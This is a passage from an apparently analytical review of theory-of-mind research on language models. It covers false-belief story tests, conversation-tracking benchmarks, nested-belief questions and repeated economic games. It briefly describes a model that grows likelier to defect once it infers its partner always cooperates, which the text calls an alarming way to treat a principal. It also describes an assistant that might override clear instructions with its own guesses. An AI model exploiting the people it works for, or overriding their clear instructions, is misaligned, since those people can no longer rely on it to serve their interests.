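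According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios for them. But the 2024 version of Kosinski's study has true-belief controls of its own. Each of its 40 newly written tasks consists of a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and a reversed version of each of the four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. The model Ullman had tested solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

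This measure is demanding: if each story had one question with two possible answers, a model that guessed would solve one task in 256, and a model that always attributed a false belief would solve none. GPT-4 must have been doing something better than either. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, reply that Kosinski's controls should also test for associative learning. They recommend ruling out rival explanations one by one, as researchers who study animals and children have done.

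### From seeing to recognizing

GPT-4 did much worse on Ullman's kind of alteration. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) gave it 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels, 20 times each. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to fill in what she loves eating. It was right only 20% of the time, far worse than guessing. Pi and colleagues then changed the stories a few words at a time to find which step the model was missing.

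| Wording of the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

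GPT-4 could use the fact that Anna knew what was in the container when a sentence was added saying she recognized it, but without that sentence it usually didn't infer that she would know. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to familiar ones, since the added sentence doesn't make the story more like the standard test. They also conclude that its theory of mind wasn't robust, because the step from seeing something to recognizing it is arguably part of theory of mind. I find the second conclusion more convincing, because telling GPT-4 that Anna "recognizes what is inside" nearly gives the answer away.

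People find these alterations hard too. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave Ullman's kind of altered story to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The researchers couldn't tell whether people and models had followed a familiar script or overlooked a physical fact, such as the transparency of a box. Ullman had assumed that these changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Because they do matter to people, a model's failure on one can't show that it lacks a theory of mind.

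### The flower on the chest

De Haan and colleagues tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering. The models were GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude, which they also tested with its reasoning turned off. Nearly every answer on the classic Sally-Anne stories earned full marks. The models also did almost perfectly on the Strange Stories, which require explaining why a character lied, joked or was sarcastic.

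Ullman's altered stories had been public for years and might have been in the models' training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. On ten of the 14 questions for which they report scores, Claude earned full marks with reasoning and 7 points out of 10 without it, while the other models earned between 8.5 and 9. The remaining four questions test two alterations, 2A (transparent containers) and 2B (objects on things rather than in them). Every model scored zero on these, except GPT-5, which got half marks on 2A.

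In problem 2B, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room, not knowing what happened there while he was away. The question is where he will look for the flower. The answer key gives the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. All the models chose the chest. In its reasoning, Claude listed the events in order, noted that Adu hadn't seen the move, and called the problem a "classic false belief task".

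De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene. A person who imagines the room notices at once that a flower on top of a suitcase is visible from the door. A language model would have to work this out in words, which the researchers expect to take many steps. They point out that one of the few Strange Stories that models struggled with also involved a visual scene. In it, a father walks into a flour-covered kitchen and remarks on how clean it is, and two models answered that he hadn't noticed the mess.

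Another explanation is that the models recognized a famous test and gave its usual answer. Claude's reasoning fits this better. If Claude had struggled to picture the scene, I would expect it to have considered what Adu could see from the door and got it wrong, but its summary doesn't mention this. (Such summaries don't always reveal how a model reached its answer, as de Haan and colleagues acknowledge.) The missing inference also doesn't seem to need many steps. Adu is in the room and the flower is in plain view, so he sees it and knows where it is. Both explanations could be true, though, since a model might be able to take these steps but not attempt them because the story looks so familiar.

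De Haan and colleagues reproduce some older scores from another study that also suggest models expect false beliefs. The scores are for ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories in the style of Sally and Anne. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. As o3-mini reasoned for longer, its score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true ones. The full o1 model didn't show this trade-off, and its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a related bias in a much smaller model, Olmo 2 13B. Verbs such as "thinks", which leave open whether the belief is true, seem to trigger that bias.

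However, the answer key may be wrong for some of the true-belief questions. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to work out the answers to ToMi, the dataset behind ParaphrasedToMi. On questions about what one character thinks another thinks, the program's answers matched all the published ones where theory of mind was needed, but only 68% where it supposedly wasn't. If ParaphrasedToMi inherited such errors, even a perfect model would lose points.

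The answer key for the flower story is also open to challenge. Ullman's version includes the sentence "John looks around the room", but de Haan and colleagues' version has no equivalent. Adu has just come in, and "will look for the flower" suggests that he hasn't seen it yet, so "on the chest" is defensible as the first place he would look. The zero scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, whichever explanation one prefers.

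Two more versions of the story would help. One would state that Adu looks around and that the flower is in plain view. A model whose only difficulty was picturing the room should then choose the suitcase, while a model that was repeating the famous answer should still choose the chest. In the other, Lin would cover the flower with a cloth, which makes the chest the right answer again, so a model that had just learned to say "suitcase" would get it wrong. The bias also matters in practice, because an assistant with it might assume that Maria still didn't know about the swap even though she had the folder open in front of her.

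### Fruit and films

These tests compare a model's answers with an answer key, which leads to disputes over the key. Muchovej and colleagues mostly avoid such disputes by testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. They built two small worlds with the same structure. In ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character likes at least one of the fruits and has beliefs, possibly mistaken, about what each container holds.

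In MovieWorld, a character at a foreign film festival can go to a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each film is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. The character doesn't speak the local language, so they may be wrong about either film's genre. The early film corresponds to the nearby box and the late film to the distant basket, so every situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other.

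Their first study tested whether a model combines costs, desires and beliefs coherently. ContainerWorld has nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires, which makes 243 situations. For each one, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container the character would open and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket". They compared these probabilities with several sets of rules, one that uses costs, desires and beliefs and others that leave out one or more of them.

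Under the full rules, the character crosses the room to the basket only if they believe that the box holds nothing but a fruit they dislike and that the basket holds something better. They do so in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so the answer is "box" about 85% of the time. A model could do well by always answering "box", but GPT-4o's answers matched the full rules more closely than they matched that strategy. Muchovej and colleagues accept that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind, at least in scenarios about choosing fruit.

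The next study tested abstractness by changing the setting from fruit to films. In MovieWorld, GPT-4o's answers still matched the full rules best, but less closely than before, and the next-best match was now a set of rules that ignores beliefs. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer what a character believed or wanted from what the character did. They then calculated how well its answers in one world predicted its answers to the matching questions in the other, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect prediction.

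| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| What the character believes | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| What the character wants | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | .39 | .20 to .57 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of answers that the other set accounts for. That share is about 23% for actions and about 3% for desires.

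The last study tested consistency. If a model's predictions and inferences come from one theory, and if it reasons in a Bayesian way, its inferences should follow from its predictions:

*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

Here *m* is the mental state to infer, *a* is the action, and *n* stands for the character's other mental states. The researchers calculated the inferences that GPT-4o's predictions implied and compared them with the inferences it actually made. Because a system could have a theory of mind without being Bayesian, they also ran an easier test, feeding the inferred mental state back in and checking whether GPT-4o predicted the original action. Suppose someone believes there are apples in the box and oranges in the basket, and walks to the basket. If GPT-4o infers that this person dislikes apples, it should also predict that a person with those beliefs who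 dislikes apples will walk to the basket. On both tests, in both worlds, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement the researchers expected.

Some of the difference between the worlds could reflect a difference in how people would act. Walking 50 steps takes little effort, but waiting another 85 minutes is a real sacrifice, so a person who would cross a room for an orange might sit through a romance rather than wait for an action film. A system with a single good theory would then predict different actions in the two worlds. Muchovej and colleagues suspect that the change from effort to time played a part. They give no correlations for people, so we don't know how close to 1 a human would get.

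The poor result for desires is harder to excuse. Waiting an hour and a half for what someone believes is an action film is, if anything, better evidence that they like action films than a short walk for oranges is that they like oranges. An assistant with the same weakness might know which contract Maria believes is in Drafts but misjudge why she wants it.

These results all come from one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested that November. They expected other models of the time to do similarly, but didn't test any. The study is therefore poor evidence about the much stronger models released since. Its method remains more useful, because most of it doesn't depend on an answer key and researchers could apply it to any model that gives probabilities for its answers.

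### Who heard what in a conversation

An assistant usually has to infer what people know from their messages and conversations. FANToM, a test that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closer to this situation. It consists of written small talk among several people, some of whom miss information because they join late or leave for a while. The questions cover what such a person believes about the missed information, which participants could answer a question about it, and which have access to it.

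All of these questions depend on who was present at a particular moment, so anyone who kept track of that should answer them all correctly. FANToM's strictest score therefore gives credit only when every answer about the same piece of information is right. GPT-4 scored 12.3 on this measure. Graduate students scored 87.5 and did about equally well on every type of question.

In 2026, a researcher reran a sample of 174 of the 870 question sets with newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. These scores are a large improvement but still well below the students' scores. The comparison is only approximate, because the researcher used a language model to grade the answers, while Kim and colleagues used simpler automatic methods.

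A strict score can make a model look more confused than it is. If a set had five questions and a model got each one right 92% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, it would get all five right only 66% of the time. If its mistakes came only from losing track of who was present, they would cluster in the same sets, and its strict score would be close to 92%. The newer models did better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something, so the form of the question caused some of their errors.

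In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 plainly failed to track knowledge when it credited a man named Nathaniel with knowing something another participant had said before he arrived. In another, GPT-5.5 left a participant named Cash off a list although he was present for the relevant exchange. It apparently did so because the text never stated outright that he had taken it in, which looks more like caution than the same failure.

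Strachan and colleagues had found similar caution in GPT-4. In one of their stories, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. It could make the inference but usually didn't state it as fact.

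The answer key is sometimes at fault here too. In one FANToM conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is listening. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and announces that she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina wasn't there when he described it. A model was marked wrong for answering yes on the grounds that Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena, but its answer is at least as good as the official one.

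### Beliefs about beliefs in late 2026

The most recent models have been improving on tests that may be too easy for them. A common way to make such tests harder is to nest beliefs, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" But if all four watched someone put the cake in a cupboard and saw each other watching, the answer is the cake's actual location.

You and colleagues define a question's *effective order* to capture this difference. Take a question about a chain of *k* people. For the first person alone, for the first two, and so on up to the whole chain, find the latest event that settles the belief in question, and call these events *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ. The effective order *r* is the number of different events among them:

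*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

Suppose we ask where Maria's colleague thinks Maria thinks the signed contract is, and the colleague knew she had saved it in Drafts on Monday. The colleague's own belief about the file's location depends on Tuesday's move, while the colleague's belief about Maria's belief depends on where she saved the file on Monday, so the effective order is 2. If Maria and her colleague had moved the file together, both beliefs would depend on the move, and the effective order of the same question would be 1.

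By this measure, many existing questions are easier than their wording suggests. In Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions have an effective order of 4. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is either the object's real location or the same as the answer to a shorter question.

You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions whose effective order always equals the length of the chain. The stories involve inattention, deception, misperception and late arrivals. The table shows how four models did in October 2026 when they had to answer without extended reasoning.

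| Model | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

With extended reasoning, their average rose to about 60% on fourth-order questions and 58% on fifth-order ones. People also find these questions very hard. In a small pilot where participants couldn't reread the stories, they correctly answered 6.7% of the fourth-order questions, compared with 41.7% of similar questions that allowed an easier route. On fourth-order questions, late-2026 models with time to reason do far better than people working from memory.

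An assistant will seldom need fourth-order reasoning, so the simpler questions are more relevant to following instructions. On the narrative half of the test, the same models averaged 90% on first-order questions and 62% on second-order questions when You and colleagues asked them to reason step by step. Second-order beliefs do matter in ordinary requests. To understand why Maria didn't mention the swap, an assistant may have to consider whether she thinks it has already heard about the swap from her colleague.

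You et al. improved these results by dividing the work. The model reads the story once and records who witnessed each event and who knew that they had witnessed it. An ordinary program then uses these records to answer the questions. With extended reasoning, this method raised average accuracy to 83% at the fourth order and 86% at the fifth. When the researchers replaced the model's records with correct ones on a subset of 90 questions, the program answered every question correctly, so the remaining errors on that subset came from the records. This gives some support to the model view, since an explicit account of who knows what made the answers more reliable. But the method handles only definite beliefs about specified facts, and leaves out uncertainty, partial trust and anything that must be inferred from a hint.

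### What inconsistency proves

If two problems really have the same mental-state structure and a model reliably answers them differently, its answers depend on something besides that structure. A single difference could be chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, which is why Pi and colleagues gave them each story 20 times. Even a reliable difference doesn't show where in the process the other influence came in. The model may have misread the physical scene, as GPT-4 perhaps did with transparent containers, or it may have reached the right conclusion and not stated it, as GPT-4 did with the curtains.

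Inconsistency also doesn't show that the model never represents mental states. People represent them, on almost any account, and still failed on half of the alterations. A system could also have a good mental-state model and not always use it. In an example from De Haan and colleagues, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, with its reasoning turned off, answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and said he would remember the toys. They conclude that models often have the ability already, that an odd prompt can lead them to a wrong answer, and that training them to reason mainly makes them better at finding the right line of reasoning.

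This defense may not persuade someone who holds the behavior view, because Maria's assistant will already have sent the wrong contract by the time anyone asks it why. They see an inconsistency only as a failure of reliability, and care about how often such failures occur and how bad they are. Someone who holds the model view also sees it as evidence about the mechanism, though weak evidence until somebody has ruled out the other explanations.

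Consistent success can also be misleading. Meta's LLaMA2-70B outperformed people on Strachan and colleagues' stories about tactless remarks, where the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that the model's advantage was illusory, and they suggest that it was biased toward attributing ignorance. A test can expose such a bias only if it includes cases where the biased answer is wrong.

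Ullman adds that the same score can justify different conclusions about a child and a machine. We have independent reasons to think that children are built to reason about minds, and they have encountered far less language than a language model has. A child who passes is therefore less likely to have picked up the pattern from thousands of similar stories. This argument seems right, but it gets weaker as researchers learn more about what happens inside these models.

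### Noticing that there is something to infer

Almost all of these tests have a limitation that altering the story can't remove. They ask what somebody thinks, knows or will do, which gives the model a hint to consider that person's mind. Maria's request to send the contract that's in Drafts contains no such hint.

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides theory of mind into two steps. A system first decides whether to consider other minds, and how deeply, and then works out what those minds contain. An assistant that sends the unsigned contract may never have considered what Maria believed, or it may have considered this and reached the wrong conclusion. Both failures lead to the same mistake but need different remedies. Practice with false-belief puzzles might help with the second failure but not the first.

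Wagner and colleagues checked how obvious existing tests make the need for theory of mind. They gave models questions from Hi-ToM and FANToM and asked how many levels of belief each question required. GPT-4o was almost always right, even though answering the questions was still challenging. So the tests are difficult because of the inference, and they can't measure whether a model would think to make it without being asked.

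Some newer tests contain fewer cues. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the dataset SimpleToM leaves words such as "sees", "believes" and "thinks" out of its stories, so a model has to use common sense to work out that one character lacks information another has. Removing the cues from the question as well requires giving the model a task and observing whether it takes the other person's knowledge into account.

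Being able to infer what users mean helps an assistant little if it seldom notices when it needs to. Suppose an assistant works out what misinformed users mean 95% of the time when prompted to consider their beliefs, and so scores 95% on a question-answering test, but considers those beliefs unprompted in only half of the cases that call for it. If it takes the other requests literally and gets them wrong, it will serve fewer than 48% of misinformed users correctly.

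The assistant could also be too ready to suspect a false belief, as some of the models above seem to be. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests come from misinformed users. If the assistant notices half of them but also suspects a mistake in 10% of the other requests, its suspicions will be right 25 times and wrong 95 times. If it only asks a short question when it is suspicious, users may just find this tiresome. If it acts on its suspicion without asking, it will replace a clear instruction with its own guess nearly four times as often as it catches a real misunderstanding. A test of whether an assistant notices false beliefs therefore has to mix requests from misinformed users with ordinary requests in which users mean exactly what they say.

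## Tests in which a model must act on what it infers

Researchers can ask Maria's assistant what Maria believes, or they can give it her request and see which file it sends. Most tests of the second kind use repeated games. A game has fixed payoffs, so researchers can calculate the best choice in each round and measure how far a model falls short of it.

### A partner who only plays rock

To measure literal theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues compare a partner's actual moves, *a*₁ to *a*_T, with the moves a model predicts, *â*₁ to *â*_T:

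prediction loss = *D*(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*_T), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*_T))

Here φ selects what the model has to predict, which could be the moves or the beliefs and intentions behind them, and *D* measures how far apart the two sequences are. In the experiments, the loss is the percentage of moves the model gets wrong.

They measure functional theory of mind by the regret defined earlier, divided by the number of rounds. Since a percentage is hard to compare with a number of points, they also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If that player does well and the model does badly, the model isn't using its predictions.

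In the simplest test, models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chose at random would average 1 point per round less than the best response. Mistral's Mixtral model predicted 96.7% of its partner's moves but fell short of the best response by 0.542 points per round. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have fallen short by 0.050. (A wrong prediction loses 1 or 2 points, or 1.5 on average, and 3.3% of 1.5 is about 0.05.) Meta's LLaMA-2 models predicted between 92% and 97% of the moves but played little or no better than chance. A simple learner that kept a table of its moves' past scores fell short by 0.083.

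The standard game-theoretic solution to Rock, Paper, Scissors is to choose each move about equally often, because no opponent can exploit that strategy. But someone who has watched a partner play rock fifty times in a row has no reason to guard against exploitation.

Mixtral could have made its predictions by continuing a repetitive text, without considering its partner at all. The prompt listed the earlier rounds one after another, and the researchers checked which move the model rated most likely to complete the next entry. When they posed the same prediction as a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell to 59.6%, and when they asked it to reason first, it fell to 33.5%, which is chance. So it isn't clear that Mixtral knew what its partner would do and failed to use that knowledge, because it may have had the knowledge only in one format.

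Even when Riemer and colleagues told LLaMA-3 70B which move its partner was about to make, it fell short by 0.238 points per round, or by 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximizing its reward. The table learner, which was told nothing, did better.

The difference was larger in two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other reverses those scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate (8 points each) than if both defect (5 each). LLaMA-3 again had its partner's next move available, but fell short by 1.343 points in the first game and 0.839 in the second, compared with 0.211 and 0.086 for the table learner.

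In these tests the moves were named with arbitrary letters, so the model had to read the payoffs to find out which move beat which. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it played slightly better when the researchers removed the payoffs from the prompt, and worse than chance when they removed the record of earlier rounds. Apparently it was repeating moves that had worked before instead of working out a reply to the move it knew was coming. Once a player knows what a partner like this will do next, it has nothing left to infer about the partner. Some of the gap between prediction and action therefore comes from failing to apply the rules of a game, which has little to do with theory of mind.

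These results don't clearly favor either the behavior view or the model view. If Mixtral's predictions didn't affect its choices, then it had no mental-state model as defined here, so its poor play can't show that such a model is useless. The table learner is better evidence for the behavior view, since it played well with nothing like a model of a mind. But a partner that always makes the same move has no beliefs that could be mistaken, so a player gains nothing by modeling its mind.

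### Playing well but predicting badly

Riemer and colleagues also found the reverse in a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Against partners who always made the same move, the model played about as well as the table learner, although it predicted only 63.7% of their moves in Rock, Paper, Scissors. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been more than seven times as high.

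They then paired it with partners that played in the style of *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that normally copies the other player's last move. The table shows regret in points per round, so lower is better.

| Game | Partner | R1 model's regret | Table learner's regret | Moves the R1 model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | Same move every time | 0.074 | 0.083 | 63.7% |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | Tit-for-tat | 0.906 | 0.224 | 38.6% |
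| Battle of the Sexes | Same move every time | 0.126 | 0.211 | 97.2% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Tit-for-tat | 0.045 | 0.468 | 94.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Same move every time | 0.121 | 0.086 | 83.1% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Tit-for-tat | 4.789 | 0.248 | 88.9% |

In the first row, the model acted well but could not state what its partner would do. This seems to support the behavior view, but the researchers collected the predictions with a separate prompt. The model may have kept track of its partner while playing and failed only when it had to state a prediction.

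The results with tit-for-tat seem closer to what the model view predicts. If the partners copied the model's last move, the rule "repeat whatever has scored best" would explain much of the pattern. That rule beats any partner who never changes moves. It also works in the Battle of the Sexes, where a player who sticks to a favorite option brings a copying partner along. But it leads to endless draws in Rock, Paper, Scissors, which gives up 1 point per round, and to endless mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model would then have a shortcut that fails in these two games when the partner starts to respond to its moves.

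Nobody has checked whether the model followed this rule. A player who always defects against a partner who copies would lose about 3 points per round, not 4.789, so the partners in that game may have behaved differently. The model also predicted most of their moves, so it could have failed at planning, since a player facing a responsive partner has to consider how each move will change the partner's next one.

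According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 had a similar problem in the Battle of the Sexes: it could predict that a partner would alternate between the two options, but it kept choosing the one it preferred. It coordinated better when researchers had it predict the partner's move before each choice. The survey lists three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it until something prompts it to, or may represent the other player's beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. GPT-4's improvement fits the second explanation, but LLaMA-3's trouble with a move it already knew doesn't fit any of the three very well.

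### Fitting models of reasoning to choices

More recent models do better. Sohail and colleagues analyzed 2,099 runs of language models and 251 people in two games, and tried to infer the players' reasoning from their choices.

In the *inspection game*, each player was an employee who chose to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that tracked the player's choices and also considered what the player expected of it. The researchers fitted several models to each group's choices over 150 rounds. One learns which action pays best and doesn't represent the employer at all. Another, called *fictitious play*, estimates the probability *p* of an inspection and updates it after every round:

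*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + η(*x*ₜ − *p*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if the employer inspected and 0 if not, and η is a learning rate. With η = 0.3, an inspection raises the estimated chance of inspection from 50% to 65%. A third model, *influence play*, adds a correction for how the employee's own choices affect what the employer expects. An employee who has been working a lot might reason that the employer now expects more work and will inspect less.

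The choices of both people and GPT-5 fitted influence play best, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned much less, and their choices fitted the model that ignores the employer. When the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, both earned more. DeepSeek's choices then fitted fictitious play, and GPT-4.1's fitted influence play.

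Better predictions can't explain all of this improvement. DeepSeek predicted no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also improved, predicted worse than chance. Before the change, DeepSeek had shirked in nearly 99% of rounds, so almost anything that made it vary its choices would probably have helped against an employer who was learning from them.

The other game was Rock, Paper, Scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. A player does best by reasoning exactly one level above the opponent, and reasoning too far ahead is as much of a mistake as not reasoning far enough. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs, and it was the only player whose scores rose as its opponents became more sophisticated. In the fitted model, GPT-5 most often reasoned one level above its opponent in all three cases, while people clearly did so only against the simplest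 program.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to the people, who had three seconds for each move and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had unlimited time and a list of the last ten rounds. These differences make it harder to conclude that GPT-5 reasons about opponents better than people do, though they matter little to whether it can adapt to an opponent.

### What a good fit shows

A fitted model can rule out some explanations. If a player ignored its opponent, an influence model would be unlikely to fit its choices much better than simple reward learning. But the best-fitting model is only the best of those tried, and it may still describe the player badly. Sohail and colleagues checked for this by having each fitted model play the game and comparing the results with the original player's. The model fitted to DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%.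 The influence model fitted to GPT-5 matched how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned, but switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. The model fitted to people matched them on all three measures.

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the researchers estimated the players' beliefs about their opponents from a model that wasn't the best fit for GPT-5, because the best one didn't give round-by-round estimates. They also excluded the 45% of rounds in which no belief was dominant. Players who more often reasoned at the right level tended to score a little higher, but none of these correlations was statistically significant.

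Even a perfect fit may not show whether a player is reasoning about the opponent's mind or following a simple rule. Suppose an opponent always plays whatever beats your last move. You could reason that after you play rock, the opponent will expect rock again and play paper, so you should play scissors. Or you could follow the rule "play the move that your last move beats," which also gives scissors after rock. The two methods always give the same answer, so no analysis of your choices in this game could show which one you used.

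A change in the game could show whether a player is reasoning about the opponent or following a rule. If you were told that the opponent hadn't seen the last round, the reasoning would no longer support scissors, but the rule still would. This is another form of the Sally-Anne test. The opponents in these experiments differed in how they responded to what they saw, but never in whether they had seen it, so GPT-5's results don't show whether it would keep track of what an opponent had seen.

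*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, to search for programs that describe players' choices. This search reduces the risk that researchers leave the right description off their list of candidates. Each language model played 300-round games of Rock, Paper, Scissors against 15 different bots. The programs that described frontier language models used more sophisticated models of the opponent than those that described people. However, even a wider search can't distinguish between two processes that always lead to the same choices.

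Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't reveal the mechanism behind them, and that they couldn't examine the internals of these models because the models are closed. Their results do rule out a general claim that language models can't act on what they infer about others. The results also fit the behavior view, since GPT-5 adapted well and nobody had to know how. Someone who holds the model view can reply that a good mental-state model is the most natural explanation of such flexible play. Both readings are reasonable, and only tests with new kinds of opponents, or an examination of a similar model's internals, could favor one over the other.

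### Opponents and speakers

A speaker like Maria normally chooses her words so that her assistant will understand them, whereas an opponent in Rock, Paper, Scissors tries to be hard to predict. The assistant can therefore reason from what a helpful speaker would have said, as Grice's driver does about the garage. Competitive games don't exercise that skill.

Games also provide information that an assistant often lacks. A player can see from the payoffs what the opponent wants and has to infer only the opponent's strategy, while an assistant may have to work out what Maria is trying to achieve. A player also gets feedback after each round and can improve over dozens of rounds, which is how the table learner did so well. The table learner would be useless for a request that Maria makes only once, because it couldn't learn anything until the client had the wrong contract.

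A model can also achieve low regret without being helpful. If a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates, the best response is to defect every time, which earns 10 points per round instead of 8 and leaves the partner with nothing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model that DeepSeek also trained to imitate R1. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the opponent always cooperating and its own probability of defecting. In one round, its probability of defecting rose sharply once it had settled on the correct belief about the opponent.

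That is much closer to a belief guiding an action than anything in Mixtral's results, but it is a single example, and the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other. It would also be an alarming way to treat a principal. Riemer and colleagues make the related point that people will probably want a system to have functional theory of mind when working with it, but won't want it to exploit them when their interests conflict.

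Failure in these games is therefore stronger evidence about assistants than success is. If a model can't adjust to someone who has played rock fifty times in a row, there is reason to doubt that it will adjust to Maria. Success shows that what a model learns about another player can affect its choices, but the model may still misunderstand requests.

*Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) tests whether an agent can infer what a simulated human principal wants from an incomplete or ambiguous instruction and then act on that inference. This is closer to Maria's case than any game is, although her instruction is clear and rests on a mistake.

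*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tests whether models adjust to different speakers. One speaker left out details that a cooperative listener could fill in. Another was more literal, so filling in details the usual way could lead to errors. Claude, GPT and Gemini models all made the expected inferences without any examples. When feedback suggested the usual reading was likely wrong, Claude still chose it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%.

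The models gave lower certainty ratings for the literal speaker's incomplete instructions, so they had apparently detected a difference. It is less clear whether Claude should also have changed its choices, since the usual guess may be no worse than any other if a speaker's omissions mean nothing. Some people kept to the usual reading with less confidence, while others began to vary their choices. Asking a question is better than either when an assistant can do so.

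### Telling the right person about the fridge

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives teams of agents household tasks in a simulated home. The agents share a goal, but each can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. In a simple case, one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm that it is there. The first agent isn't asked what the second one knows. It has to realize that the second can confirm only what it has seen or been told, and tell it about the bowl.

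Juneja and colleagues count a task as solved if everything in the house ends up as it should. They measure literal theory of mind separately, with questions at the end of the task, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. They also removed tasks that agents couldn't complete even when every agent had all the private information, so that failures wouldn't simply reflect trouble moving objects.

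The headline result is that none of seven models solved even one task from a hard set in all three attempts. The models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average, but the two results aren't comparable because the first requires success three times in a row. On single attempts, the models solved about 5% of the hard tasks on average, still far below 45%.

The gap is much less consistent on the standard tasks. The table gives average scores over single attempts and leaves out three models whose runs were incomplete.

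| Model | Standard tasks solved | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks solved | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

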